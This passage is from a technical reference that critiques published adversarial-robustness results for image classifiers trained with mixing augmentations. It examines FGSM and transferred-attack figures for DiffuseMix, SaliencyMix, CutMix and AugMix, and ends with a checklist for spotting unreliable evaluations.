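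The figures are probably error rates on clean images. The table compares them with Kim and colleagues' results for the same architecture, and all numbers are errors in percent.

| Training | "FGSM error" in DiffuseMix | Clean error in Puzzle Mix | FGSM error in Puzzle Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.67 | 23.67 | 88.89 |
| Mixup | 23.16 | 23.16 | 70.09 |
| CutMix | 23.20 | 23.20 | 86.38 |
| AugMix | 43.33 | 24.69 | 76.99 |
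| Puzzle Mix | 19.62 | 19.62 | 79.47 |

For every baseline except AugMix, the error under attack equals the clean error to two decimals, and the same is true of all the baselines that DiffuseMix lists for Tiny ImageNet. The AugMix figure of 43.33% is the clean error of CutMix on Tiny ImageNet, so it looks like a copying error from a neighbouring cell. DiffuseMix's own error under attack, 17.38%, is slightly lower than its clean error of 17.50%, which would mean the attack made the classifier more accurate.

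Islam and colleagues write that they created the attacked images by adapting fast adversarial training, a method that trains on one-step attacks. They don't make clear whether the classifiers also trained on such images, and they give no attack radius. These omissions matter little if the numbers are clean errors, because the 43.33% then doesn't measure how AugMix performs under attack.

### FGSM on ImageNet

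In *SaliencyMix*, Uddin, Monira and colleagues (2020) train classifiers on images made by pasting the most eye-catching part of one photograph onto another. They attacked ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with FGSM. Accuracy under attack was 8.2% with standard training, 11.5% with Cutout, 24.4% with Mixup, 31.0% with CutMix and 32.96% with SaliencyMix. The training they describe uses no adversarial examples. They state no attack radius with these results, and they tested none of the four methods covered in this reference.

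They credit the gain to the network learning to look at the whole object. That may help on clean images, but a one-step attack can't establish that it takes a larger perturbation to make the network err.

In *Observations on K-image Expansion of Image-Mixing Augmentation*, Jeong, Cha and colleagues (2023) tested ResNet-50 networks against both one-step and transferred attacks. For the one-step attack, they used FGSM at 8/255 with each network's own gradients. For the transferred attacks, they ran PGD on two substitutes, a second ResNet-50 and a ResNet-152, and tested the resulting images on the original networks. The table gives accuracy in percent.

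| Training | FGSM on the network itself | PGD images from another ResNet-50 | PGD images from a ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14.34 | 40.74 | 46.01 |
| CutMix | 40.89 | 43.38 | 51.06 |
| CutMix with three images | 32.90 | 43.63 | 51.73 |

CutMix gains 26.6 points under FGSM but only 2.6 and 5.1 under the transferred attacks. An attacker with the network's own gradients should do far better than one who has to rely on another network. The difference between the two is 26 points for standard training but only 2.5 for CutMix, which suggests that FGSM is failing on the CutMix network.

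Even the standard network's 14.34% accuracy is too high, since PGD left a standard ResNet-50 with almost no accuracy at a quarter of this radius in the experiment by Calian and colleagues. Jeong and colleagues report no PGD attack on the CutMix network itself, which would settle the question.

### Attacks made on one network and used on another

Transferred attacks are a realistic threat when an attacker can't see the network's weights. Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, studied a harder version in which the altered image must make the unseen network choose one particular wrong class.

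The M3D attack trains a generator, a network that turns any photograph into an attacked one, against two substitutes that both start as standard ResNet-50 networks. The substitutes learn to classify the attacked images as differently from each other as possible while still classifying clean photographs correctly. The generator learns to make both substitutes classify its images as the target class, so its changes have to work on two different networks.

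The table gives the percentage of attacked ImageNet images that each unseen ResNet-50 assigned to the target class. TTP is an earlier generator-based attack.

| Training of the unseen network | TTP, 16/255 | M3D, 16/255 | M3D, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 73.09 | 90.09 | 94.26 |
| Stylized plus original images | 87.40 | 95.57 | 97.53 |
| Stylized images only | 30.17 | 65.36 | 81.71 |
| Adversarial, L2 radius 0.1 | 45.40 | 67.13 | 92.19 |
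| Adversarial, L2 radius 0.5 | 1.99 | 4.10 | 44.48 |
| Adversarial, L-infinity 0.5/255 | 4.63 | 7.82 | 65.20 |
| Adversarial, L-infinity 1/255 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 22.84 |

AugMix offers almost no protection here. With the same substitutes and radius, M3D succeeded on 92% to 94% of images against standard networks of four other architectures, so an AugMix network is about as easy to attack as a standard network of a different architecture. Training on stylized and original images together does no better. But the radius is four times the usual 4/255 for ImageNet, and the results don't show how transfer compares at the usual radius.

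The network trained only on stylized images resists transferred attacks better than the AugMix network does, yet it had the lowest accuracy of all 48 networks when Gavrikov and Keuper attacked each one directly. Transfer depends on how similar the two networks are, as well as on how small a change is enough to cause a mistake. A network that ignores texture probably uses different features from a standard ResNet-50, so changes designed to fool one work less well on the other. This difference doesn't protect the network from a direct attack, which uses its own weights.

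Low success rates against the adversarially trained networks also need careful interpretation. M3D reached its target class on only 7.82% of images, but a network trained against changes of 0.5/255 is very unlikely to survive a direct attack at 16/255. The 7.82% also isn't an error rate, since the network may have misclassified many of the other images as something other than the target.

The success rate also depends on the attack. Against AugMix at 16/255, GAP, the weakest of the older generators tested, succeeded 51.57% of the time, compared with 73.09% for TTP and 90.09% for M3D. Testing only GAP would have made it seem that AugMix stopped almost half of the attempts.

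Resistance to transferred attacks therefore shows robustness only against an attacker who has no access to the network, uses this particular method and starts from these substitutes. It doesn't show robustness against an attacker who sends the network many queries, as Square Attack does, or who builds a closer substitute, which is easy for AugMix because its weights are public.

### Signs of an unreliable evaluation

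A reader can check most claims of this kind from the paper's own tables.

- Look for the clean error beside the error under attack. An attack that leaves the two almost equal at a radius such as 8/255 has probably failed, unless the network had strong adversarial training.
- Find the norm, the radius and the image size. Without them, a figure such as SaliencyMix's 32.96% can't be compared with anything.
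- See whether any of the networks trained on attacked images. If only the proposed method did, as in the PGD comparison for Puzzle Mix, the gain may have nothing to do with augmentation.
- Count the steps, and check that together they are long enough to cross the radius. Doubling their number should barely change the result.
- Check for restarts from random points.
- Compare direct attacks with transferred ones. If images made on another network do as much damage as an attack with full access, the direct attack is too weak.
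- Look for AutoAttack, or at least for one attack that needs no gradients.
- Follow accuracy as the radius grows, and distrust the attack if accuracy levels off before it reaches 0%.
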